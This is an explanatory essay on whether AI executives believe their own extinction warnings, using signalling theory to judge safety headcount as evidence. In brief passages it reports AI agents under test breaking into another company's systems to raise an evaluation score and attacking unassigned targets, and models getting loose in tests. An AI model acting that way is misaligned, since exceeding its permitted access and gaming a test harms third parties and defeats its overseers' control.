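# Safety headcount as evidence that AI executives believe their own risk warnings

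## What do AI executives say about catastrophe, and why is their sincerity doubted?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI). The heads of several of these companies have said publicly that AI could do civilisation-scale damage, and some have signed warnings of human extinction. They also build and sell the technology, so critics ask whether they mean it. One proposed test is a company's safety headcount, the number of full-time staff whose main work is reducing harm from its AI.

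### The warnings

The best-known warning is a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists among its signatories Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, and points out that the industry leaders among them were warning about technology they were building themselves. The sentence gives no probability or date, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and people who put it at one in four could both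 sign it, and signing committed them to no action.

Amodei has gone further and given numbers. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. By October he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, as quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). Asked at a Washington conference in September 2025 for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported.

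That last figure is often misread. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained a year later that some people who talk about doom mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Amodei's wording fits any of these, yet Windows Central turned it into a 25 percent chance of AI "dooming us all". The figure's precision is also doubtful, because inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

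Other industry leaders have made similar remarks. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, has put the risk at around 20%. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" while describing himself as an optimist. These estimates are high, but the numbers alone are no reason to dismiss them as sales talk, because some people without a product to sell also give high ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, says 10% to 20%. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, disagrees. He regards any such number as a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

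In 2026 the warnings became more urgent. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it, Fortune (2026) reported. That summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said that he had felt this breach "viscerally", and that society might need AI companies to pace their work to give it time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the second week of September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives".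 Tens of millions of people saw the post within days.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the result. And the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. A more capable swarm with the same faults, he feared, could within six to twelve months take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

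- outside evaluators working inside each company with access like that of an employee, which Anthropic committed to at once and alone
- common safety standards, and limits on the rate of progress, among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments

He added that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

His rivals answered within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to let outside evaluators in, while Musk made no promises. Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

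### Sincere belief, marketing, or a bid for favourable rules

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that month imagined ordinary Americans giving the obvious reply: "Then why are you racing to build it?" The column observed that critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Two companies' plans to sell shares to the public added to the doubt. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a sale at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own at more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

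The simplest reading is that the leaders say catastrophe is a serious possibility because they believe it. In a post that supports this reading, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that this was not a marketing stunt. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon's word carries some extra weight because he was attacking the companies, but he was speaking of AI builders in general. Marks's statement is closer to evidence about the leadership, but Anthropic still employed him. Many people took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or calculated fear marketing, so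 staff testimony met the same suspicion as the leaders' warnings.

Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing, because a warning about a product's power is also a boast about it. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described as "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies that need so much capital have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and asks what could be more powerful than one that can cause extinction. Customers may well react differently from investors. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) judges talk of danger effective for fundraising "but a scary pitch to consumers".

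Other critics suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they regulate, for example by burdening smaller rivals. On the evening Amodei's essay appeared, David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. The companies openly want rules. After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Two months earlier, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded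 standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. An executive who feared catastrophe would presumably also ask for such rules, because a law, unlike a private resolution, binds competitors.

More than one of these readings can be true of the same person. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a share sale, and he describes the warnings as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make safety something on which AI companies compete. If that strategy works, a reputation for taking the danger seriously will earn money, as Amodei intends. An executive can therefore profit from a warning and still believe it, but the profit makes the warning weaker evidence of belief, because an executive who saw no danger would also have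 a reason to give it.

This matters more because outsiders can't check the danger themselves. The large labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead, so their leaders often warn about progress that no one else can see. Voters and legislators have to decide how far to trust them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

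### Belief, motive and conduct

Arguments about sincerity tend to run together what an executive believes, what moves the executive to speak or to build, and what the company does. Only the first is a question of sincerity. (Whether the belief is correct is a further matter again, since a perfectly sincere executive can be wrong about the risk.)

AI executives can fear what they are building and still build it, so the most common mistake is to treat the building alone as proof that they aren't afraid. Coxon, who has no interest in defending either company, wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Marks likewise attributed the continued building to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible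 competitors. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers may both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, because it takes the lead if its rival slows and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't. They therefore end up in a race that neither wanted, even if both fear the outcome.

Some executives also accept the risk. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and he paired his 25% chance of disaster with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Musk said in July 2025 that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI would not turn out well, and that he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. That is an odd response to a possible catastrophe, but it suggests he doesn't think the danger is invented.

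Cautious conduct is also hard to interpret. After their models got loose during tests, both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. Either fear of catastrophe or fear of action by Congress would explain that. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The caution also had limits, since OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

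People within a company can also hold different views. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, as saying that its safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most". A firm can evidently employ people who are very worried without letting them decide much, in which case their worry is poor evidence of what the chief executive thinks.

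### What safety staff do

Outsiders can observe at least some of a company's hiring, but any count of safety staff depends on which of several different jobs it includes.

Alignment researchers, such as Hubinger's team, try to make models act as their developers intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to learn why it behaves as it does, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has compared to giving the model an MRI scan. Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Under the policy Amodei described at the Council on Foreign Relations, these measurements determine how strict Anthropic's precautions have to be. Misuse-safeguards staff build the filters and monitoring meant to stop customers from using a model to cause harm. Security staff protect the models from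 theft and the company's systems from intruders. Policy staff write the company's internal rules and argue for legislation, and a critic who suspects regulatory capture would call some of them lobbyists.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them. Publishing an essay about catastrophe costs an executive almost nothing, whereas a company has to pay its safety researchers every month with money it could have spent on other staff. Does that spending make the warnings believable?

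## When does spending make a statement believable?

Spending makes a statement believable when it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. This condition is the central result of signalling theory, the part of game theory that studies how someone with private knowledge can convince others who cannot check it. A large sum isn't enough on its own, because a company that stands to gain a great deal from being believed will spend a great deal whether or not it is sincere. Economists developed the theory to explain why employers care about degrees, and political scientists have used it to explain why some threats of war work.

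With AI companies, the private knowledge is what the leaders really think. The simplest analysis divides leaders into believers, who think catastrophe is a serious possibility, and non-believers, who don't but may claim to.

### What a free statement can convey

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Cheap talk can still carry information. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* cover the two extremes. If speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, the speaker has no reason to mislead and can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener learns nothing useful.

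In most conversations, the speaker's and listener's interests agree only in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this case. Suppose a speaker knows some quantity and wants the listener to think it a bit higher than it is. The listener expects exaggeration, so an exact figure won't be credible, but a coarser message that in effect reports only a range of values can be. The more closely the two sides' interests agree, the more the listener can learn. An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 7% might therefore be able to convey "not negligible" but not "7%".

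Executives and the public both want to survive, so the warnings carry some weight. But their interests in the company's share price differ, and a listener learns nothing from a warning that benefits the executive equally whether or not the executive believes it.

Models of cheap talk assume that the speaker can lie freely. Other models assume that listeners can verify every claim, so the speaker can withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum. A claim about how an AI model behaved in a test could sit near the verifiable end if outsiders had access to the model. Outsiders can't directly verify what a chief executive believes, so they have to test claims about it against what the executive does.

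### Spence's job applicants

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of how actions reveal hidden facts. An employer can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. In Spence's example, workers in one group each produce 1 unit of value and workers in the other produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort and time as well as fees.

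Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who qualifies ends up with 2 − y*, and is better off not qualifying if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker who qualifies ends up with 2 − y*/2, and is better off qualifying if y* is less than 2. Only the more productive workers will therefore qualify if the requirement is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, qualifying would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive worker with 1.25 instead of 1. Economists call this a separating outcome, because the two types act differently.

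Education in this example teaches nothing the employer can use. It works as a signal only because less productive workers would be worse off if they got it. This depends on what Spence called the critical assumption, that the signal costs less for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. An action that meets this condition is a costly signal in the strict sense.

If education cost both groups the same, any requirement worth meeting for one would be worth meeting for the other. Spence showed that such a requirement can survive anyway. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. All the applicants get the 0.4 units, because 1.5 minus the 0.4 that education costs leaves them with 1.1, which is more than 1. The employer then finds that educated workers produce 1.5 on average,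 as it expected, and never discovers that the requirement is pointless. This is called a pooling outcome, because both groups act alike and their actions don't reveal which group they belong to. Safety teams could easily end up this way, with every AI company keeping one because not having one would look bad.

A signal becomes less informative when everyone can send it equally easily, as recently happened with job applications. A well-written application used to tell employers something about the applicant because it took skill and effort. Language models made good writing easy for everyone. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from a large online labour platform to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more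 often, than in the market before language models.

Spence added a warning that matters a good deal for safety staff. Education can be useful and still work as a signal, but if it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop being a signal.

### The condition for a safety team

The same reasoning gives a test for safety headcount. Suppose a company employs s safety staff, each costing c a year in salary, computing power and other expenses. Each also brings the company a yearly return, apart from any gain in reputation for sincerity, which a believer values at v_B and a non-believer at v_N. The team's net yearly cost is then (c − v_B)s to a believer and (c − v_N)s to a non-believer. Let R be what the company gains in a year if people believe its warnings.

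A non-believer who hires the team and convinces people gains R and pays (c − v_N)s, so imitation doesn't pay if the net cost is at least R. A believer will hire the team as long as its own net cost is no more than R. The types separate when both conditions hold:

(c − v_N)s ≥ R ≥ (c − v_B)s

The important condition is that a signal must cost an imitator at least as much as the imitator would gain from being believed. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) uses the same rule in a model of senders who can get help from AI. In that model, the least costly signal that separates genuine senders from imitators costs an imitator exactly what the imitator would gain from being believed.

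To illustrate the condition with invented figures, suppose each safety employee costs $1.5m a year and returns $0.5m to an executive who doesn't believe the warnings and $1.2m to one who does. The net cost per employee is then $1m for the non-believer and $0.3m for the believer. If being believed is worth $400m a year, the non-believer breaks even at 400 employees and the believer at about 1,333.

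| Assumptions | Smallest team that separates | Largest team a believer would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| R = $400m, v_N = $0.5m | 400 | 1,333 |
| R = $4bn, v_N = $0.5m | 4,000 | 13,333 |
| R = $400m, v_N = $1.5m | none | 1,333 |

In the first case a team of 200 proves nothing. It costs a non-believer $200m net, which is a lot of money, but it buys a reputation worth twice as much. In the second case even a team of 2,000 would prove nothing. A gain of $4bn is not far-fetched for a company hoping to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, since a rise of 0.2% in the price would be enough. In the third case safety staff pay for themselves at any company, so no number of them could put a non-believer off. (The return to a believer would presumably rise as well, but that makes no difference to the result.)

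If R rises with a growing company's value while its safety team stays the same size, a team that was once large enough to separate the types will become too small to do so, even though nobody has been dismissed and the leaders' beliefs haven't changed.

The condition treats every member of the team as equally useful, but the first safety hires probably benefit the company much more than the thousandth. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that invest in safety to avoid the reputational losses and penalties that follow accidents, even if they don't fear catastrophe. Suppose the first 300 people pay for themselves this way and only the rest have the net costs above. The smallest informative team then rises from 400 to 700, because a company would want the first 300 whether or not its executives believed their warnings.

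The values v_B and v_N differ because the two leaderships expect their researchers to prevent different amounts of harm. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a year of one researcher's work removes a millionth of the risk, a leadership that puts the risk at 20% would value that work at $2m, and one that puts it at 0.1% would value it at $10,000. A believer who counted the whole loss, including losses to outsiders, would value every researcher at more than the $1.5m they cost and would keep hiring even if nobody were watching. My figure of $1.2m would be too low for such a leadership, and its team would have no upper limit.

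An executive who believes the warnings but thinks extra safety researchers would achieve little would value them about as much as an executive who doesn't believe the warnings, so we could not tell the two apart by headcount.

The condition also assumes that both types gain equally from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a case where the gains differ, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A restrained government and an aggressive one would both like adversaries to believe this, because it lowers the risk of a preventive attack. The aggressive one gains more, since it also gets the chance to dominate them later, so it will match any up-front cost that the restrained one would pay. In the safety-team example, the non-believer's net cost per head is 3.3 times the believer's,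 so spending can still separate the two unless the non-believer gains more than 3.3 times as much from being believed. That could happen if a reputation for caution persuaded regulators to leave a company alone and only the non-believer meant to exploit that freedom.

### Money already spent and money at stake

Costs also differ in when they fall. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) argued that a national leader can make a threat credible either by sinking costs, such as paying to mobilise troops, or by tying hands, which means making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking. Sunk costs reveal something about the leader's motives, while tied hands also change what the leader will want to do later. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war.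 Fearon found it puzzling that the model's logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. Part of the answer may be that real signals combine the two types. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modelled mobilisation as an action that sinks costs and also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning, and found that bluffing becomes possible.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two mechanisms to Fearon's two. The sender can incur the cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what the sender does later, which makes four combinations. Quek tested how people respond to each. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory. Each learned that the threat had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, under one of the four mechanisms, and rated from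 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out.

| Mechanism | How the sender pays | Example | Average rating at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Maintaining the base | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if the sender backs down | A public threat that voters will remember | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
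| Reducible costs | Now, but the sender recovers some by following through | Bomb shelters for civilians | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility with each increase. Installment costs did worst, as even the highest was not reliably more convincing than a free threat. The participants were judging a fictional border dispute, and their ratings show what people find convincing, which may differ from what ought to convince them. Still, a payroll consists largely of installment costs, so the result suggests that a small safety team may earn a company no more trust than a press release.

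Salaries that a company has already paid are sunk costs. Next year's salaries are installment costs, which Quek considers weaker because the company may stop paying them. A published promise about safety can tie a company's hands. But a promise to stop if a model proves dangerous seems easy to make to an executive who doesn't believe the warnings, because they expect never to have to keep it.

Reducible costs best explain how the same payroll can have a higher net cost for one company than for another. A bomb shelter is worth more to a government that intends to fight. Likewise, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities is worth more to a company that will hold back a model that fails than to one that pays the same salaries but will release the model regardless.

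### Odds instead of proof

Nobody outside a company knows R or v_N well enough to say whether its team passes the test, and some non-believers will keep a large team out of habit or because they misjudge what it earns. A weaker version of the argument is about how far a safety team should shift an observer's opinion.

Suppose 100 companies warn of catastrophe, and the leaders of 50 believe their own warnings. If 90% of the companies with sincere leaders and 60% of the others would keep a sizeable safety team, then 45 of the first group and 30 of the second have one. Sincere leaders run 45 of the 75 companies with such a team, so seeing one should raise an observer's confidence in the leaders' sincerity from 50% to only 60%.

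The quantity doing the work is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if the leaders believe the risk than if they do not. Here it is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds before seeing the team by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A sceptic who started at 20% would rise to 27%. If only 10% of non-believers would keep such a team, the ratio would be 9 and an observer who began at 50% would end at 90%. Perfect separation makes the ratio infinite, and pooling makes it 1. The percentages are assumptions, but they show where the disagreement lies. Almost everyone would expect a believer to hire safety staff, so the dispute is really about how many non-believers would do the same. (A missing team could shift opinion further, and downwards.)

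Several weak signals can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. A second observation with a ratio of 1.5, such as a detailed safety report, would raise the observer's confidence from 60% to 69%. But if the team and the report both exist because large customers demand them, an observer who knows about the team could already have expected the report, so the report adds almost no evidence.

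### Applications to AI

The Georgetown University research centre CSET applied the four mechanisms to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. The brief lists public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, sustained verification of AI systems as installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as reducible costs. Some of the work that safety staff do therefore falls under these mechanisms. The brief also looks at how companies signal when they release language models, using Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude as one example.

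CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price "if they back down or fail to make good" on it. This fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender pays either way. It also omits Spence's requirement that the signal cost insincere senders more. A reader who used the definition to test sincerity could easily count an expensive action as evidence of sincerity even if any company would take it. CSET cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

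*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) starts from a signal's "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send the signal successfully without doing the thing it stands for. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator can hardly fake its agility, while harmless frogs do copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Most signals fall between these, and cost can make up for fakeability if it isn't too high for honest senders. Headcount is fakeable in a way that education in Spence's model is not, because a company can move its content moderators into a department with "safety" in the name and double its safety headcount overnight at no cost. The calculations above assume that every person counted is an addition to the payroll, but for a relabelled employee the non-believer's extra cost is zero.

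Rosenstock also applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If investors or legislators began rewarding companies for safety headcount, companies would have more incentive to relabel staff, and headcount would become less informative.

The third application concerns companies' warnings to each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A rival may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the danger, since a lab gains ground if it frightens its competitor into slowing down. A lab that discloses selectively to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in the evidence it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being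 able to verify the evidence itself. Even a compelling warning may fail to produce joint action, because labs that fear falling behind set the threshold for action too high.

Executives do not need to back a claim with spending if rivals can check the evidence for it. Such checks help show whether a danger is real, but they are much less useful for showing whether an executive fears it.

All of this work simplifies the company. Belief comes in degrees, so an executive who puts the risk at 5% doesn't fit neatly into either type. A leader may also have mixed motives, hiring half of a safety team out of fear and the other half to please customers, and the total headcount won't show the proportions.

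Founders, boards and investors bargain over the budget, so safety headcount may reflect who won an argument more than what the chief executive thinks. Rosenstock similarly argues that the people who write a company's ethical principles can be honest even if the document is useless for predicting what the company will do. The people in charge also change. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, and show that a signal that would be credible if the sender's aims were fixed can fail when those aims may change.

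Employers in Spence's model hire people, find out how productive they are, and correct their beliefs before the next round of hiring. The public never finds out what a chief executive truly believed, so a mistaken reading of safety headcount could last indefinitely. Unlike Spence's job seekers, AI companies face the same audiences year after year, so they could in principle lose a reputation for honesty, but only if someone catches them being dishonest.

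Companies address several audiences, which differ in what they can see. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to buyers who are not all equally well informed. A researcher weighing a job offer can often judge whether a safety team does serious work, while a voter sees only its headcount. The audiences also react differently to the warnings, so R in the formula is a sum of gains and losses from investors, customers, recruits and governments. Critics who call the warnings marketing assume that this sum is large and positive. If belief in the warnings drove away more business than it attracted, R would be negative, and an executive who didn't believe the warnings would have no reason to issue them. The warnings would then be good evidence of sincerity even from a company with no safety team.

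## Do warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI?

The charge that warnings of catastrophe are marketing combines at least four claims: that the warnings make the product seem powerful, bring free press coverage, attract good researchers, and draw attention away from present dangers to distant ones. Any of these effects would give an executive who saw no danger a reason to warn of it, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

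### Danger as a sign of power

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that warnings about AI also help to attract investors. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on five kinds of risk ranging from rogue AI systems to extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The article calls the essay "a pitch deck too" and argues that its messages also appeal to investors. If AI is the most consequential technology in history, investors will want to own some of it. If Anthropic is the responsible company, they should prefer its shares, and if China is catching up, buying them is patriotic.

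The timing of Amodei's essay is weak evidence that the warning helped to raise money. Investors seldom arrange $30 billion in 17 days, so most of them had probably decided before they could read the essay. Amodei could have timed it to suit the funding round, but Anthropic warns and raises money so often that almost any warning would have come shortly before or after a round. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total raised by October at $141 billion.

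*The Adolescence of Technology* is also less gloomy than its reputation. Amodei tells readers to avoid "doomerism", which for him includes both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. A good pitch would express the same hope, because people don't invest in something they think is certain to end in disaster.

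If companies want to convey how powerful AI is, they can do it with promises as well as warnings. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two hopeful essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which imagines the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Both present advanced AI as inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable, and both admit risks while remaining optimistic overall. Barkett accepts that a sceptic could read such essays as signals that keep valuations up, and considers this reading incomplete but not wrong. Close reading shows how the essays claim authority but, as Barkett acknowledges, can't show whether they persuade anyone.

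An executive who wanted only to impress investors could therefore have talked only about cures and prosperity. A warning's one advantage over a promise is that it appears to go against the speaker's interest. Readers discount a salesman's boasts because they expect him to boast, but he sounds honest when he admits that the product might kill them. This advantage shrinks as more readers see such admissions as part of the sales pitch.

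The theory also has a free-rider problem. If talk of extinction makes AI in general look powerful, Anthropic's warnings raise the value of every AI company, including those that never warn. A company seeking an edge over its rivals would do better to describe the danger as general and itself as the exception. Some of Anthropic's statements fit this strategy. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). But a company posing as the safe choice would not want newspapers to report Hubinger's statement, made when he backed Coxon in September, that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (State of AI, *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill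 Us*, 2026).

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered whether talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading, but they found no evidence that the talk caused the rise. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it both brought in money and made people worry about where the technology was heading. Their argument removes a reason for believing in the effect but doesn't rule it out. Ruling it out would take a different kind of study, such as one that showed a warning to only some investors or customers and compared what the two groups were willing to pay.

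### Headlines and recruits

Fear draws press coverage, but the publicity theory also requires that the coverage help the company. After Coxon's resignation, sceptics on LinkedIn and elsewhere suggested that the episode was staged ahead of Anthropic's share sale. State of AI accepts that talk of doom has been good for Anthropic but doubts the theory, because companies about to sell shares control their communications to prevent this kind of coverage. A bank handling such a sale would not want headlines reporting that its client's head of alignment science admits to having no plan.

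Anthropic's response supports that view. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* presented the staff warnings as a hindrance to the listing, and the company responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. Anthropic would have had less reason to reassure people if it had thought fear was selling its shares. A cynic could reply that reassurance is also part of the sales pitch, since a company can look responsible only if there is a danger to manage. But publicity about danger can also hurt the company. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI, even one it had no part in, could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

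The evidence on recruitment is thinner but fits the theory better. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He worked on pretraining, the main stage in building a model, so that reputation helped Anthropic hire someone who would make its models more capable. One case doesn't show how common this is. But a researcher with offers from several rich companies can choose on grounds other than pay, so an executive who wanted the best staff would have a reason to sound worried even without believing the warnings.

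Unlike investors and voters, recruits soon see the company from inside. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. He left within the year. An employer that attracts people by talking about extinction will end up with staff who take extinction seriously, and some of them will act on it. The warnings are therefore riskier for leaders who don't mean them, because their conduct is more likely to disappoint the people they hired. But Coxon's resignation hurt Anthropic even though he thought its staff were sincere, so sincerity doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid this harm.

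### Distant dangers and present harms

The distraction argument is about politics more than sales. Its proponents hold that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from harms AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating people unfairly because of biased data. Swoboda and colleagues describe several critics' versions of it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards the extinction narrative as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies, and she questions the credibility of those who praised the technology before warning about it. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants attention on known problems. A 2023 editorial in Nature added that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion of rules.

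Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and leads executives to dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

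They doubt most of this. Executives dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries too, and usually did it by playing risks down. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that present harms still worry companies when their brand is at stake. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. Searches for AI ethics had grown or held steady. Frightening legislators would also be a risky way to escape regulation, because frightened legislators may well regulate more. (Whether companies want particular rules is a separate charge.)

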